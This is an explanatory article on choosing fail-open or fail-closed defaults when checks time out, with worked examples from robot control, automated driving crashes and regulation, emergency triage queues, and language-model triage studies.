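Many systems check an action before carrying it out. If the check runs out of time, a fail-open system lets the action go ahead and a fail-closed system blocks it. Neither is always safer. For example, when the power fails, the lock on a fire exit should open, but the lock on a drug cabinet should stay shut.

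*The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes using an action's risk to decide what happens at the cut-off. In this design, a separate component scores each action that an AI system proposes. If the score doesn't arrive in time, the system blocks high-risk actions, such as irreversible operations and those that need special privileges. It may allow lower-risk actions, but it must log them and refer them for review. If timeouts keep happening, the whole system switches to a more restricted mode.

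A wrong decision does less harm if it can be reversed. Suppose a program is due to delete some old files but hasn't finished checking whether anyone still needs them. There is a 5% chance that someone does, and waiting causes a loss of 1. If the deletion is permanent and deleting needed files causes a loss of 100, the expected loss from going ahead is 5, so the program should wait. If it instead moves the files to a folder from which anyone can restore them, and having to restore them causes a loss of 2, the expected loss is 0.1, so it should go ahead. Making an action reversible can therefore change the better default from waiting (fail-closed) to going ahead (fail-open).

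Blocking an action can be irreversible too. Malomgré and Simoens describe a patient who reports dizziness after starting a new medicine. An AI assistant drafts a reassuring reply, but the check on it is too uncertain, so the system holds the reply and queues the case for review. This prevents bad advice but leaves the patient without any advice. If the dizziness is a sign of something serious, the safety of the block depends on how soon someone reads the queue. A fail-closed default like this also needs a deadline for the human review.

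### Repeating the last output

Repeating the previous output is a common fallback, and it is fairly safe when the output is a position. A robot arm that receives the same target position again stays where it is. If the output is a speed or a force, the effect of repeating it builds up. An arm that keeps moving at 0.5 m/s travels 25 cm in half a second and 1 m in two seconds. A constant force that accelerates the arm at 2 m/s² from rest also moves it 25 cm in the first half second, but after two seconds the arm has travelled 4 m and is moving at 4 m/s. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns against repeating speeds and torques (turning forces) indefinitely for this reason.

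Setting the output to zero, the standard alternative, isn't always safe either. *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* (Schenato, 2009) compared zeroing the output with holding its last value in controllers whose commands sometimes get lost. Holding seems better while the system is still settling, because the ideal command is probably close to the previous one. Zero is reasonable later, because in a stable system the ideal command tends towards zero. Neither was always better, even in the simplest systems, and the result depended on how often commands got lost and how the designer weighed errors against control effort.

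A third option is to send several future commands at once, so the machine can carry out the next planned step if a new plan doesn't arrive. A longer sequence covers a longer gap, but its later commands rely on older observations.

*Physical AI* recommends giving the sender a lease, which is permission to act that ends at a set time unless the machine renews it. When the lease runs out, the machine starts a fallback suited to its physical state. A moving base might brake, while a gripper carrying something might keep a limited grip. The machine should renew the lease only after the component that monitors the task has completed a full check. A "still running" signal isn't enough, because one part of a program can keep sending it after the monitoring part has frozen.

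### The output contract

Designers can write these decisions down as an output contract, a list of conditions that must hold whenever the cut-off comes. The contract needs at least five clauses.

1. A valid output arrives by the deadline in every case. An output is valid if the receiver can act on it as it stands. A crash, an empty message or half a sentence violates this clause. So does "unable to decide", unless the receiver has a set response to it, and so does an answer that was ready on time but reached the machine late. A simple way to comply is to store the fallback in the output slot before the computation starts, and replace it only with complete answers.

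2. The output is in the permitted set at every possible cut-off. The permitted set contains the outputs that are acceptable in the current situation, such as the speeds from which a robot can still stop. A single moment at which a cut-off would release anything else violates the clause. For example, if a program updates a robot's speed and then its direction, a cut-off between the two steps sends the new speed with the old direction, a combination that nobody planned. The program should switch both in one step that can't stop halfway. This clause allows an answer to get worse with more time, as long as it stays in the set. Conditional monotonicity, which rules that out, is a stricter property.

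3. The output carries a label that says whether it is partial and how old its data are. The age runs from the moment the sensor took the measurement. Suppose data are usable for 200 ms, and the clocks may disagree by 10 ms. A command based on an image must then expire 190 ms after the camera took it. If the image waited 100 ms in a queue and the model took 5 ms, 85 ms remain. A system that counts from the image's arrival at the model would allow 185 ms, which violates the clause. Presenting a fallback as a finished answer also violates it, as does recording a missing measurement as zero.

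4. A late answer causes no action. Suppose the leak monitor times out and the fallback closes a gas valve. If the late answer then arrives, says "no leak" and reopens the valve, the system has violated the clause. Numbering the commands lets the receiver recognise and reject old ones. The system may log a late answer, but it needs fresh data before it resumes normal control. A related problem arises when a command goes out on time and the confirmation gets lost. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that moves a vial to a rack. If the controller hears nothing and repeats the command, the robot may pick up a second object. The controller should record the outcome as unknown and look at the rack before trying again.

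5. The contract states how many fallbacks may occur in a row, and what happens at the limit. Suppose a robot arm is moving at 0.5 m/s, 10 cm from an obstacle, and needs 5 cm to stop. If each control cycle lasts 50 ms, every repeated command moves it 2.5 cm, so it can repeat the last speed twice and must then brake. A limit on the average rate alone violates the clause, because it permits long runs of fallbacks. So does a counter that returns to zero whenever the software restarts.

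Some systems also need a limit on the overall rate of lost commands. Schenato showed that if errors grow on their own, as they do in a two-wheeled balancing robot, no controller of the type he studied can keep the system stable once the loss rate passes a critical value. In the simplest case, with independent losses, that value is 1/λ², where λ is the factor by which an uncorrected error grows in each cycle. If errors double every cycle, the system must lose fewer than a quarter of its commands. If they grow by 10%, it can lose up to 83% before it becomes unstable, although it will perform badly long before that.

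## Driving: braking, stopping and pulling over

A planner has no neutral output while the car is moving. If it returns nothing at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the car travels another 25 m in the next second, in whatever direction its wheels point. Braking hard can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the car brakes at 7 m/s² with another car 25 m behind it at the same speed. If the driver behind takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at a relative speed of 10.5 m/s. If the first car slows at only 2 m/s², the driver behind has plenty of room, but the first car needs 156 m to stop instead of 45 m.

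Engineers call the fallback a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the stopped state at the end of it a minimal risk condition. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) classifies these manoeuvres and sets minimum requirements for the two simplest, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. A straight stop needs no steering, so it still works when the software has lost track of the lane, but on a bend it takes the car out of its lane. A car braking from 20 m/s on a bend of 200 m radius stops about 2 m from the centre of its lane if it brakes at 7 m/s², and about 6 m from it at 4 m/s².

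| Response | What it needs | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking in a straight line | Working brakes | Traffic behind may hit the car, and on a bend it leaves its lane |
| Stopping in lane | Brakes, steering and a view of the lane | The stopped car blocks traffic and may be hit |
| Pulling over | All of these, plus a view of the space beside the car and time to reach it | The car may hit someone it hasn't detected |
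| Continuing a verified plan | A plan made earlier that still holds | The situation may no longer match the plan's assumptions |

The best choice depends on what has failed. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from Britain's standards body, BSI, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and stop gently with its hazard lights on. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) might stop immediately.

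People disagree about when stopping in a traffic lane is acceptable. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) points out that human drivers also do it, for instance when a driveshaft breaks or they have a heart attack. But we accept a stop caused by a heart attack only because nobody can redesign the driver, whereas designers can give an automated car spare sensors and computers so that one failure doesn't force it to stop in its lane.

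### Keeping a verified stop ready

A car can only continue a verified plan if the plan exists before anything goes wrong. Pek and Althoff (2020), in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a method that prepares one in every planning cycle. The car's ordinary planner, which may be a neural network, proposes an intended trajectory that suits the most likely behaviour of other traffic. A separate program then works through these steps:

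1. It predicts every position that each other road user could legally reach over the next few seconds.
2. It finds the time-to-react, which is the last moment on the intended trajectory at which the car can still avoid all those positions.
3. It plans a fail-safe trajectory starting at that moment. It tries braking first and, if braking isn't enough, a swerve into the next lane.
4. It requires the fail-safe trajectory to end in an "invariably safe" state, one from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
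5. If all of this succeeds, the car adopts the intended trajectory up to the time-to-react, with the fail-safe trajectory attached to the end. If any step fails, the car keeps the combined trajectory from the previous cycle, including its stop.

The proof that the car always has a safe plan is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, and staying there is safe. In each later cycle, it either gets a new verified trajectory or still has the last one. Missing the planning deadline therefore has the same effect as finding no safe plan. In either case, the car doesn't have to brake at once. If the time-to-react is 3 s away and the car replans four times a second, the planner has about 12 more attempts before the stop begins.

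To decide whether the car is safe behind another vehicle, the program calculates the gap it needs in order to stop:

gap = v²/2a − v_b²/2a_b + vδ

Here v is the car's speed, a its braking rate and δ the delay before its brakes act, while v_b and a_b are the speed and braking rate of the vehicle ahead. The formula assumes that the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the car. In the experiments, a was 4 m/s², a_b was 5 m/s² and δ was 0.3 s. With both vehicles at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), the formula gives a gap of 24.2 − 19.3 + 4.2, or about 9 m. Swerving 3.5 m sideways at 8 m/s² takes 1.24 s, including the steering delay, and a gap of 3.8 m is enough. A swerve can therefore start later than braking, provided the next lane is free.

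Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series at speeds of up to 15 m/s, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one experiment they replaced the ordinary planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and made the car weave, and the car still stopped in front of a foam dummy. In other experiments it swerved around a simulated car that cut in and braked, and around a foam pedestrian whose movement they simulated. Verification took 13 to 26 ms in these three scenarios.

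They also checked how often the method would intervene in real traffic by running the program on recordings of a person driving a 17 km route near Munich four times. On the drive with the most interventions, the program tried to verify the driver's current course 6,157 times and failed 101 times (1.64%). About half of the failures were justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead or because the sensor data were too uncertain. The other half were false alarms. Most of these arose because the program didn't know the right-of-way rules, and about a quarter because the mathematical solver failed. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30%, after which the car could have continued.

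The guarantee depends on the car detecting obstacles as soon as they come into view. It also covers only legal behaviour by others, though the prediction can adjust to someone who is already breaking a rule. The method is therefore a way to avoid causing crashes, but the car may still crash if another driver unexpectedly breaks a rule. Pek and Althoff say that one could then prove the other party was at fault.

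A companion paper, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), tested the approach on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner did not account for other road users. Benjamin Heydecker, a transport researcher quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, noted that the guarantee applies to specified road and traffic environments. A car can also become too cautious if it considers everything other road users could do. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) addresses this with a method that learns during the drive what nearby drivers are likely to do and narrows their predicted positions accordingly.

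### Tempe, 2018

The Uber test car in Tempe had no such fallback stop, and its software assumed that an object it could not identify would move very little. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) at night when a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

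| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
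| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software needed an object's past positions to work out how it was moving, but it discarded them every time it changed the object's classification. After each change, it treated the woman as stationary or assigned her the usual goal for the new category, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to travel along the lane. A pedestrian outside a crosswalk had no preset goal. The software could still have used her observed speed to predict that she would cross if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

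The third clause of the output contract rules out treating an object's unknown speed as zero. Pek and Althoff's method would instead mark every position the object could reach. Their experiments capped pedestrians' speed at 2 m/s. At that speed a person can move 5.2 m in 2.6 s, more than the width of a lane.

The speeds in the NTSB's timeline give a rough deadline for the decision to brake. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second, so reaching full braking took 1.4 s. Within these limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop from 20 m/s. It was that far from the point of impact about 2.2 s before the crash. The software recognised the danger 1.2 s before the crash, about a second too late to stop.

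It then did nothing for another second, because Uber had programmed an "action suppression" period before any emergency braking. This gave the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During this second, the car covered most of the remaining 22 m. When it ended, 0.2 s before impact, the software calculated that the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. It was designed not to brake hard in that case, even to reduce the force of the crash, so it sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 mph (17.4 m/s).

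Full braking at 7 m/s² from the moment of recognition would have cut the impact speed to about 8 m/s, ignoring any delay in the brakes. With the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the impact speed would have been between 15 and 16 m/s, so removing the one-second delay alone would have helped only a little. Instead of waiting to rule out a false alarm, a car can start braking moderately while it checks, and release the brakes if there is no hazard.

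The design relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but gave her no signal when action suppression began. Uber had also set Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to be off while its software was driving. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before impact. She started steering 0.02 s before the car hit the pedestrian and braked 0.7 s after. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its failure to guard against operators becoming complacent.

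After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as permitted even if a collision is unavoidable. It also made Volvo's systems available again.

### San Francisco, 2023

A fallback can be dangerous even if the car carries it out as designed. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car moved off with the woman underneath it and dragged her about 6 m at up to 7.7 mph (3.4 m/s).

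Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor knock from another car, because it clears the road. But the decision to pull over relies on the software's model of the scene, and a collision is one of the events most likely to make that model wrong. The car was already stationary, so waiting would have meant blocking a lane. If moving a car with a person underneath is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, then under the threshold rule from the previous section, the car should stay put whenever the probability that someone is underneath exceeds 0.1%. Few systems could be confident enough just after a crash that nobody is there, particularly if their sensors can't see beneath the car.

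Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so they would stay stopped after similar collisions. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits.

### The San Francisco blackout, December 2025

Staying still can also cause harm when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped and blocked streets.

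*Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the event, explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but may also ask a remote worker to confirm that a choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed. Some cars waited too long for replies and added to the congestion.

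A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and cars send 25. After half an hour, 150 requests are waiting, and a new one takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front of the queue. The staff still spend the same time on each request, so tests that measure only that time wouldn't reveal the problem.

Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dark signals. Its account gives a figure of 7,000 crossings but not how many cars got stuck or how long they waited, so the size of its own contribution is unclear. Critics were more concerned about a larger emergency. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University called for federal regulation of remote operations,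 including backup for a catastrophic failure.

During the power cut, Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. Within days it announced that it was giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders. The software change reduces the load on remote staff but removes some human checks, so its effect on safety depends on how often those checks caught bad decisions.

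A car also needs a fallback for when no reply comes. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes a German law under which an autonomous vehicle must put itself into a risk-minimising state when it reaches a system limit, is impaired by a malfunction, or reaches the edge of its permitted operating conditions. The paper points out that by the time a car needs remote help, it may already be outside the conditions it was designed for and much less able to react. It is therefore safer for the car to request confirmation well before a junction, while it still has somewhere to stop, and to pull over if no reply comes within a set time.

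### The 2026 UN regulation

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185, which sets rules for approving automated driving systems. The rules cover vehicles including cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object by the end of January 2027, according to the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July.

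The regulation uses the term "mitigated risk condition" for the state that a fallback must reach. It specifies when a car must reach this state, but not how. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance on the end state, which expects the car to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. It could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and on what the car can still do. A British paper on the regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists five reasons for going into a mitigated risk condition:

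- a collision
- a fault
- a remote command that disables the system
- leaving the conditions for which the system was designed
- a failed handover to the person who was supposed to take over

This flexibility lets manufacturers choose a stop that suits the failure, but they must show that it is safe. The regulation relies more on a manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on tests with a pass mark, as Japan's representative explained in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. However, a May 2026 amendment to a parallel global regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), sets a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a table entry on fallback to a mitigated risk condition. At that rate a car takes 5 s to stop from 20 m/s, so a manufacturer can't treat this kind of stop as a substitute for emergency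 braking.

A car can reach a mitigated risk condition and still have stopped somewhere unsafe. Manufacturers must report when a car needed to reach this state and failed. In April 2026, when the text was still a draft, the engineering association SAE noted two gaps in this reporting rule, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes. The rule didn't require a report if the car reached the state but stopped in an unsafe place, or if it came into conflict with other road users on the way. The draft also didn't define an unsafe place. Stopping in the middle of a dark junction could therefore count as a successful fallback under this rule, and so could a pull-over that endangers someone. Other reporting rules may still apply, for instance if someone is hurt.

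Several countries proposed further changes in October 2026, two of which concern deadlines. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with the European Transport Safety Council, want a car to go straight to a mitigated risk condition if there is too little time to hand control to a person. If the person still isn't ready when the time for a handover runs out, the car would have to abandon the handover and do the same. Britain suggested considering new requirements for how a car must behave when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

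## Clinical triage: sorting patients when the assessment is unfinished

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from level 1, for patients who need life-saving treatment immediately, to level 5, for those who can safely wait. Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent.

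Trauma surgeons accept much more over-triage than under-triage, because an unnecessary alert wastes a team's time but a missed injury can kill. The American College of Surgeons' benchmarks were under-triage below 5% and over-triage below 50%, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The American Association for the Surgery of Trauma (AAST) says the College sets no limit on over-triage but suggests that 25–35% is typical. AAST warns that too much over-triage can overwhelm a hospital until it can't treat anyone properly. Researchers who studied more than 93,000 adults first assessed outside trauma centres found under-triage of 69% and over-triage of 53%, both above the benchmarks, Becker's Hospital Review reports.

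### Four outputs for an unfinished assessment

The ESI asks up to four questions in order:

- A. Does the patient need life-saving treatment now? If so, they are level 1.
- B. Are they at high risk, confused or in severe pain? If so, they are level 2.
- C. How many kinds of resource, such as blood tests or scans, will they need? None means level 5 and one means level 4.
- D. If they need two or more, are their vital signs in the danger zone? If so, they are level 2, and otherwise level 3.

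Suppose software stops after answering no to questions A and B. It has ruled out level 1 but not level 2, because abnormal vital signs could still place the patient at that level. If it had also checked the vital signs before stopping and found them normal, only levels 3 to 5 would remain. The order of the checks therefore affects how useful an interrupted assessment is.

At this point the software could return any of four outputs.

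- It could raise the urgency to level 2, the highest level it hasn't ruled out. This protects the patient, but everyone they overtake waits longer.
- It could keep the patient's place in the queue. This takes no computation, but the patient still slips back whenever the software moves someone else ahead.
- It could return the range, such as "levels 2 to 5, vital signs not checked". This tells a nurse what to do next, but the department needs a rule for where a range goes in the queue. (A neural network with early exits can produce a similar range, called a prediction set.)
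- It could call a clinician with the findings so far. This is the best option if someone is free. The message has to list the checks that the software didn't finish, because "no danger signs found" is misleading if it never looked at the vital signs.

### How delay changes the choice

In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, Horvitz and Rutledge (1991) described Protos, a program that weighed the value of further computation against the harm of delaying treatment. They measured the harm in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. Rutledge, who had worked in emergency medicine, estimated how many micromorts each second of delay adds for a given condition, and how that rate changes with vital signs such as blood pressure.

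A triage system has to multiply the rate at which a condition adds risk by the probability that the patient has it. Suppose one patient has a 10% chance of a condition that adds 200 micromorts per second, and another has a 60% chance of a condition that adds 20. Waiting adds an expected 20 micromorts per second for the first patient and 12 for the second. If both take equally long to treat, the first patient should be treated first, even though they are probably not seriously ill.

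Delay also raises the threshold for treatment, which is still harm/(harm + benefit), because the benefit shrinks with time. If treatment has a harm of 0.1 for a patient without the condition and a benefit of 0.6 for one with it, it is worthwhile when the probability of the condition is above 14%. If delay reduces the benefit to 0.1, the threshold rises to 50%. A patient with a 30% chance of the condition should therefore get the treatment at the start but not after the delay.

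In one test, Protos had to distinguish heart failure from a dangerously low volume of blood. Both cause low blood pressure, but one treatment removes fluid and the other adds it, so the wrong choice can kill. Protos used bounded conditioning to narrow the upper and lower bounds on the probability of heart failure. With the default penalty for delay, it stopped after 115 seconds, when the lower bound passed the threshold for treating heart failure, and recommended that treatment. Horvitz and Rutledge then lowered the patient's blood pressure, which made the benefit of treatment decay eight times as fast. This time Protos stopped after 30 seconds, while the threshold still lay between the two bounds, and used their midpoint to make the same recommendation.

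Protos behaved similarly on a separate breathing problem, stopping after 20 seconds, or after 40 when the case was less critical. But small changes in the estimated harm from delay sometimes changed the recommended treatment, and a higher estimate could even make Protos compute for longer, because the threshold moved along with the bounds. Designers who use such estimates should check whether plausible errors in them would change the output.

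### Raising every unfinished case

Suppose 60 scans, six of them urgent, are waiting for one radiologist. Triage software flags the scans it finds urgent and any it can't finish assessing in time. If its finished assessments are always right, it flags all six urgent scans. If it runs out of time on 5% of the other 54, it flags 8.7 scans on average, and 69% of those are urgent. At 40%, it flags 27.6, and only 22% are urgent.

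| Non-urgent scans cut off and raised | Scans flagged | Share of flagged scans that are urgent | Average wait for an urgent scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 100% | 25 min |
| 5% | 8.7 | 69% | 39 min |
| 40% | 27.6 | 22% | 133 min |
| All | 60 | 10% | 295 min |

Over-triage, measured as the share of flagged scans that aren't urgent, is 31% in the second row, which is within the surgeons' typical range, and 78% in the third. In the last row the flags have no effect, so the radiologist again reads scans in arrival order.

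Keeping unfinished scans in their original place in the queue isn't clearly better. Suppose the software also runs out of time on 40% of the urgent scans. The table compares three ways of handling unfinished scans.

| Unfinished scans are read | Wait if the software recognised the urgent scan | Wait if it was cut off | Average for urgent scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the flagged scans | 133 min | 133 min | 133 min |
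| With the cleared scans, in arrival order | 15 min | 310 min | 133 min |
| After the flagged scans but before the cleared ones | 15 min | 148 min | 68 min |

The first two methods have the same average wait but spread the waiting differently. If patients must be seen within an hour, keeping unfinished scans in place is better, because at least 60% of urgent patients are seen in time, compared with about a quarter when those scans are raised. If patients can wait five hours, raising the scans is better, with nearly all urgent patients seen in time rather than about 80%.

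The third method halves the average wait. Moving scans of unknown urgency up the queue mixes them with scans known to be urgent, and leaving them in place mixes them with scans that the software has cleared. A separate middle group avoids both problems, but the queue can only have one if the software marks which assessments are unfinished.

A second clinician could do better still by quickly checking the 24 unfinished scans. At two minutes per scan, they would reach an urgent one after about 26 minutes on average. But if the software fails completely, quickly checking all 60 scans takes two hours.

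These figures assume that urgent and non-urgent scans are equally likely to be cut off. If urgent scans take longer to analyse, a larger share of the unfinished scans will be urgent, which makes it more worthwhile to raise the priority of unfinished scans.

### Radiology triage software in the United States

Hospitals already use software that flags scans for early reading, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device. In 2018 the agency authorised the first such product, for suspected strokes, through its de novo pathway for new kinds of device (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*). Later products can use the 510(k) route, where the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA has cleared more than 87 of these products, according to *A Quantitative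 Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). The federal regulation for this category, 21 CFR 892.2080, specifies that the software does not remove scans from the reading queue and that ordinary reading remains the default for every scan.

A radiologist still reads a scan that the software hasn't processed, but may read it later than they would have without the software. In the model that Mastrianni and colleagues use, the radiologist reads flagged scans first, and a scan that no product checks waits with those the software has cleared. A scan whose analysis times out will also join that group if the software sends no flag.

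Both papers come from FDA researchers, who used queueing theory to estimate how much waiting time the software saves. In the main example from Thompson and colleagues, one radiologist is busy 80% of the time and takes 10 minutes per scan, and 10% of patients have the disease. The software flags 95% of diseased patients and 12% of the others. A flagged scan interrupts whatever the radiologist is reading. On average, the radiologist reaches a diseased patient's scan 36 minutes sooner.

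Under the formulas, every scan waits 40 minutes on average without the software. With it, flagged scans wait an average of 2 minutes and the rest wait 50, so a diseased patient whom the software misses waits 10 minutes longer on average. If the radiologist is busy only 30% of the time, the software saves diseased patients about 3 minutes on average. It saves them no time if it flags every scan.

Thompson and colleagues did not model time-outs, but their formulas can be extended to cover them. Suppose the software runs out of time on 40% of scans. The average wait for a diseased patient then rises from 4 minutes to 9 if the software raises the unfinished scans, to 20 if it leaves them unflagged, and to between 6 and 7 if it puts them in a separate middle group. Raising works much better here than in the example with 60 scans because scans arrive one at a time, so flagged ones rarely wait for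 each other. Raising is therefore a reasonable default in normal operation, but a poor one after an outage, when many scans are waiting at once.

Thompson and colleagues also cite evidence that for every 15 minutes sooner stroke patients are treated, 3.9% of them end up less disabled. At that rate, reading a scan 36 minutes sooner would help about 9% of patients, provided that treatment also starts 36 minutes sooner.

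Software that flags some urgent conditions can make patients with other urgent conditions wait longer. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a queue with three conditions: a blocked large artery in the brain and two kinds of bleeding around it. The software looked for the blockage and one kind of bleeding. Patients with the other kind waited significantly longer than they would have without the software, although a few benefited when it flagged them by mistake.

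In a simpler simulation with software only for blocked arteries, patients with that condition saved the most time when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of other patients. Patients with bleeding then waited up to 15 minutes longer. As false alarms increased further, the time saved shrank and the extra wait grew to about 50 minutes. Data from real hospitals have not yet confirmed these multi-condition results.

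### Language models in triage

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on growing portions of conversations between a nurse and a patient. The models were asked for an ESI level at five points, the first after four turns, when the patient had explained why they came, and the last at the end of the conversation. A language model generated 425 of the conversations from real patient records, and clinicians wrote the other 50. Neither this study nor the triage studies below interrupted a model while it was computing, but this one comes closest because it cut the input short.

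The models did not improve as they received more of the conversation. Every model under-triaged level 1 patients at all five points in the conversation. Removing the opening turns changed the models' accuracy throughout, but removing later turns made almost no difference. In the four models with visible probabilities, the typical probability of the correct level fell by a factor of two to six from the first point to the last. The models could extract warning signs from the later turns when asked to, but they did not use them properly in choosing a level.

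In a further test on 50 of the generated conversations, the models could assign a triage level at any point or wait for more information. Most assigned one about a quarter or half of the way through the remaining conversation. Three clinicians given the same choice usually waited longer. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the recorded level and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.943, and the best model scored 0.295. The best model score with a complete written record was 0.701, so tests on finished records overstate how well a model will do partway through an interview.

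The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and newer ones may do better. The test also used roughly equal numbers of patients at each level, unlike a real emergency department. Srirag and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in the main runs, but turning it on helped only one small model, and only slightly.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five models and found that all assigned level 1 far too rarely. Gemini-3-Flash, the most accurate, assigned it to 1.6% of cases, compared with 16.8% in the records. Even if all of those were correct, it under-triaged at least 90% of level 1 patients. It placed 78% of level 1 patients at level 2, which is a smaller error than placing them at level 4 or 5, but a patient who needs resuscitation can't wait behind everyone else at level 2. Each model was within one level of the record in more than 82% of cases, so a score that allows errors of one level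 would hide this problem.

A better measure counts how many levels each error misses by. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) uses

U(r) = Pr(ŷ − y ≥ r)

where y is the recorded ESI level, ŷ is the model's, and r is the number of levels missed. If a model places 20 patients in 100 one level too low and another 5 two levels too low, U(1) is 25% and U(2) is 5%. The ranking of models changed with r, so the model that under-triages least often isn't necessarily the one that makes the fewest large errors.

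The same study examined whether a model's stated confidence warns of severe under-triage, meaning assigning level 4 or 5 to a patient recorded as level 1 or 2. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence in these cases, but the models in general did not. A rule that calls a clinician when confidence is low can therefore work with some models but miss the worst errors of others.

Lansiaux and Chazard (2025), in *Development and Comparative Evaluation of Three Artificial Intelligence Models*, compared three types of model on seven months of records from a French emergency department. The language model was the most accurate. Their main measure was agreement with the French triage scale, but agreement alone doesn't separate under-triage from over-triage.

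### Thinking budgets in medical reasoning

Bi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning*, limited how much reasoning models could use to answer medical exam questions. They tested 15 sets of 200 multiple-choice questions with budgets from zero to 1,024 reasoning tokens, and also with no limit. They set the budget directly for the Qwen3 models. They let each DeepSeek-R1 model finish its reasoning, cut the text to the required length, and had the model answer from what was left. This resembles a real cut-off because the model produced its reasoning with no information about where it would be cut, although nothing interrupted the model while it was running.

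Reasoning raised accuracy by 15–20% for smaller models and 5–10% for larger ones. Most of the gain came within the first 256 tokens, with little more after 512. Bi and colleagues also fitted a formula in which accuracy rises with 0.08 times the logarithm of the token budget. It implies a gain of 44 percentage points by 256 tokens, far more than they measured, so designers should rely on the measurements.

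These averages can hide answers that get worse as the token budget grows. One question described a woman with diabetes whose nerve damage began six months before the diabetes was diagnosed. That timing pointed to a different cause, an abnormal protein in her blood. The largest Qwen3 model gave the correct answer with budgets of up to 128 tokens. At 256 tokens it named four possible causes, at 512 it named three, and at 1,024 it gave only the correct one again. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters was also right at first, but at 512 tokens it attributed the damage to diabetes alone.

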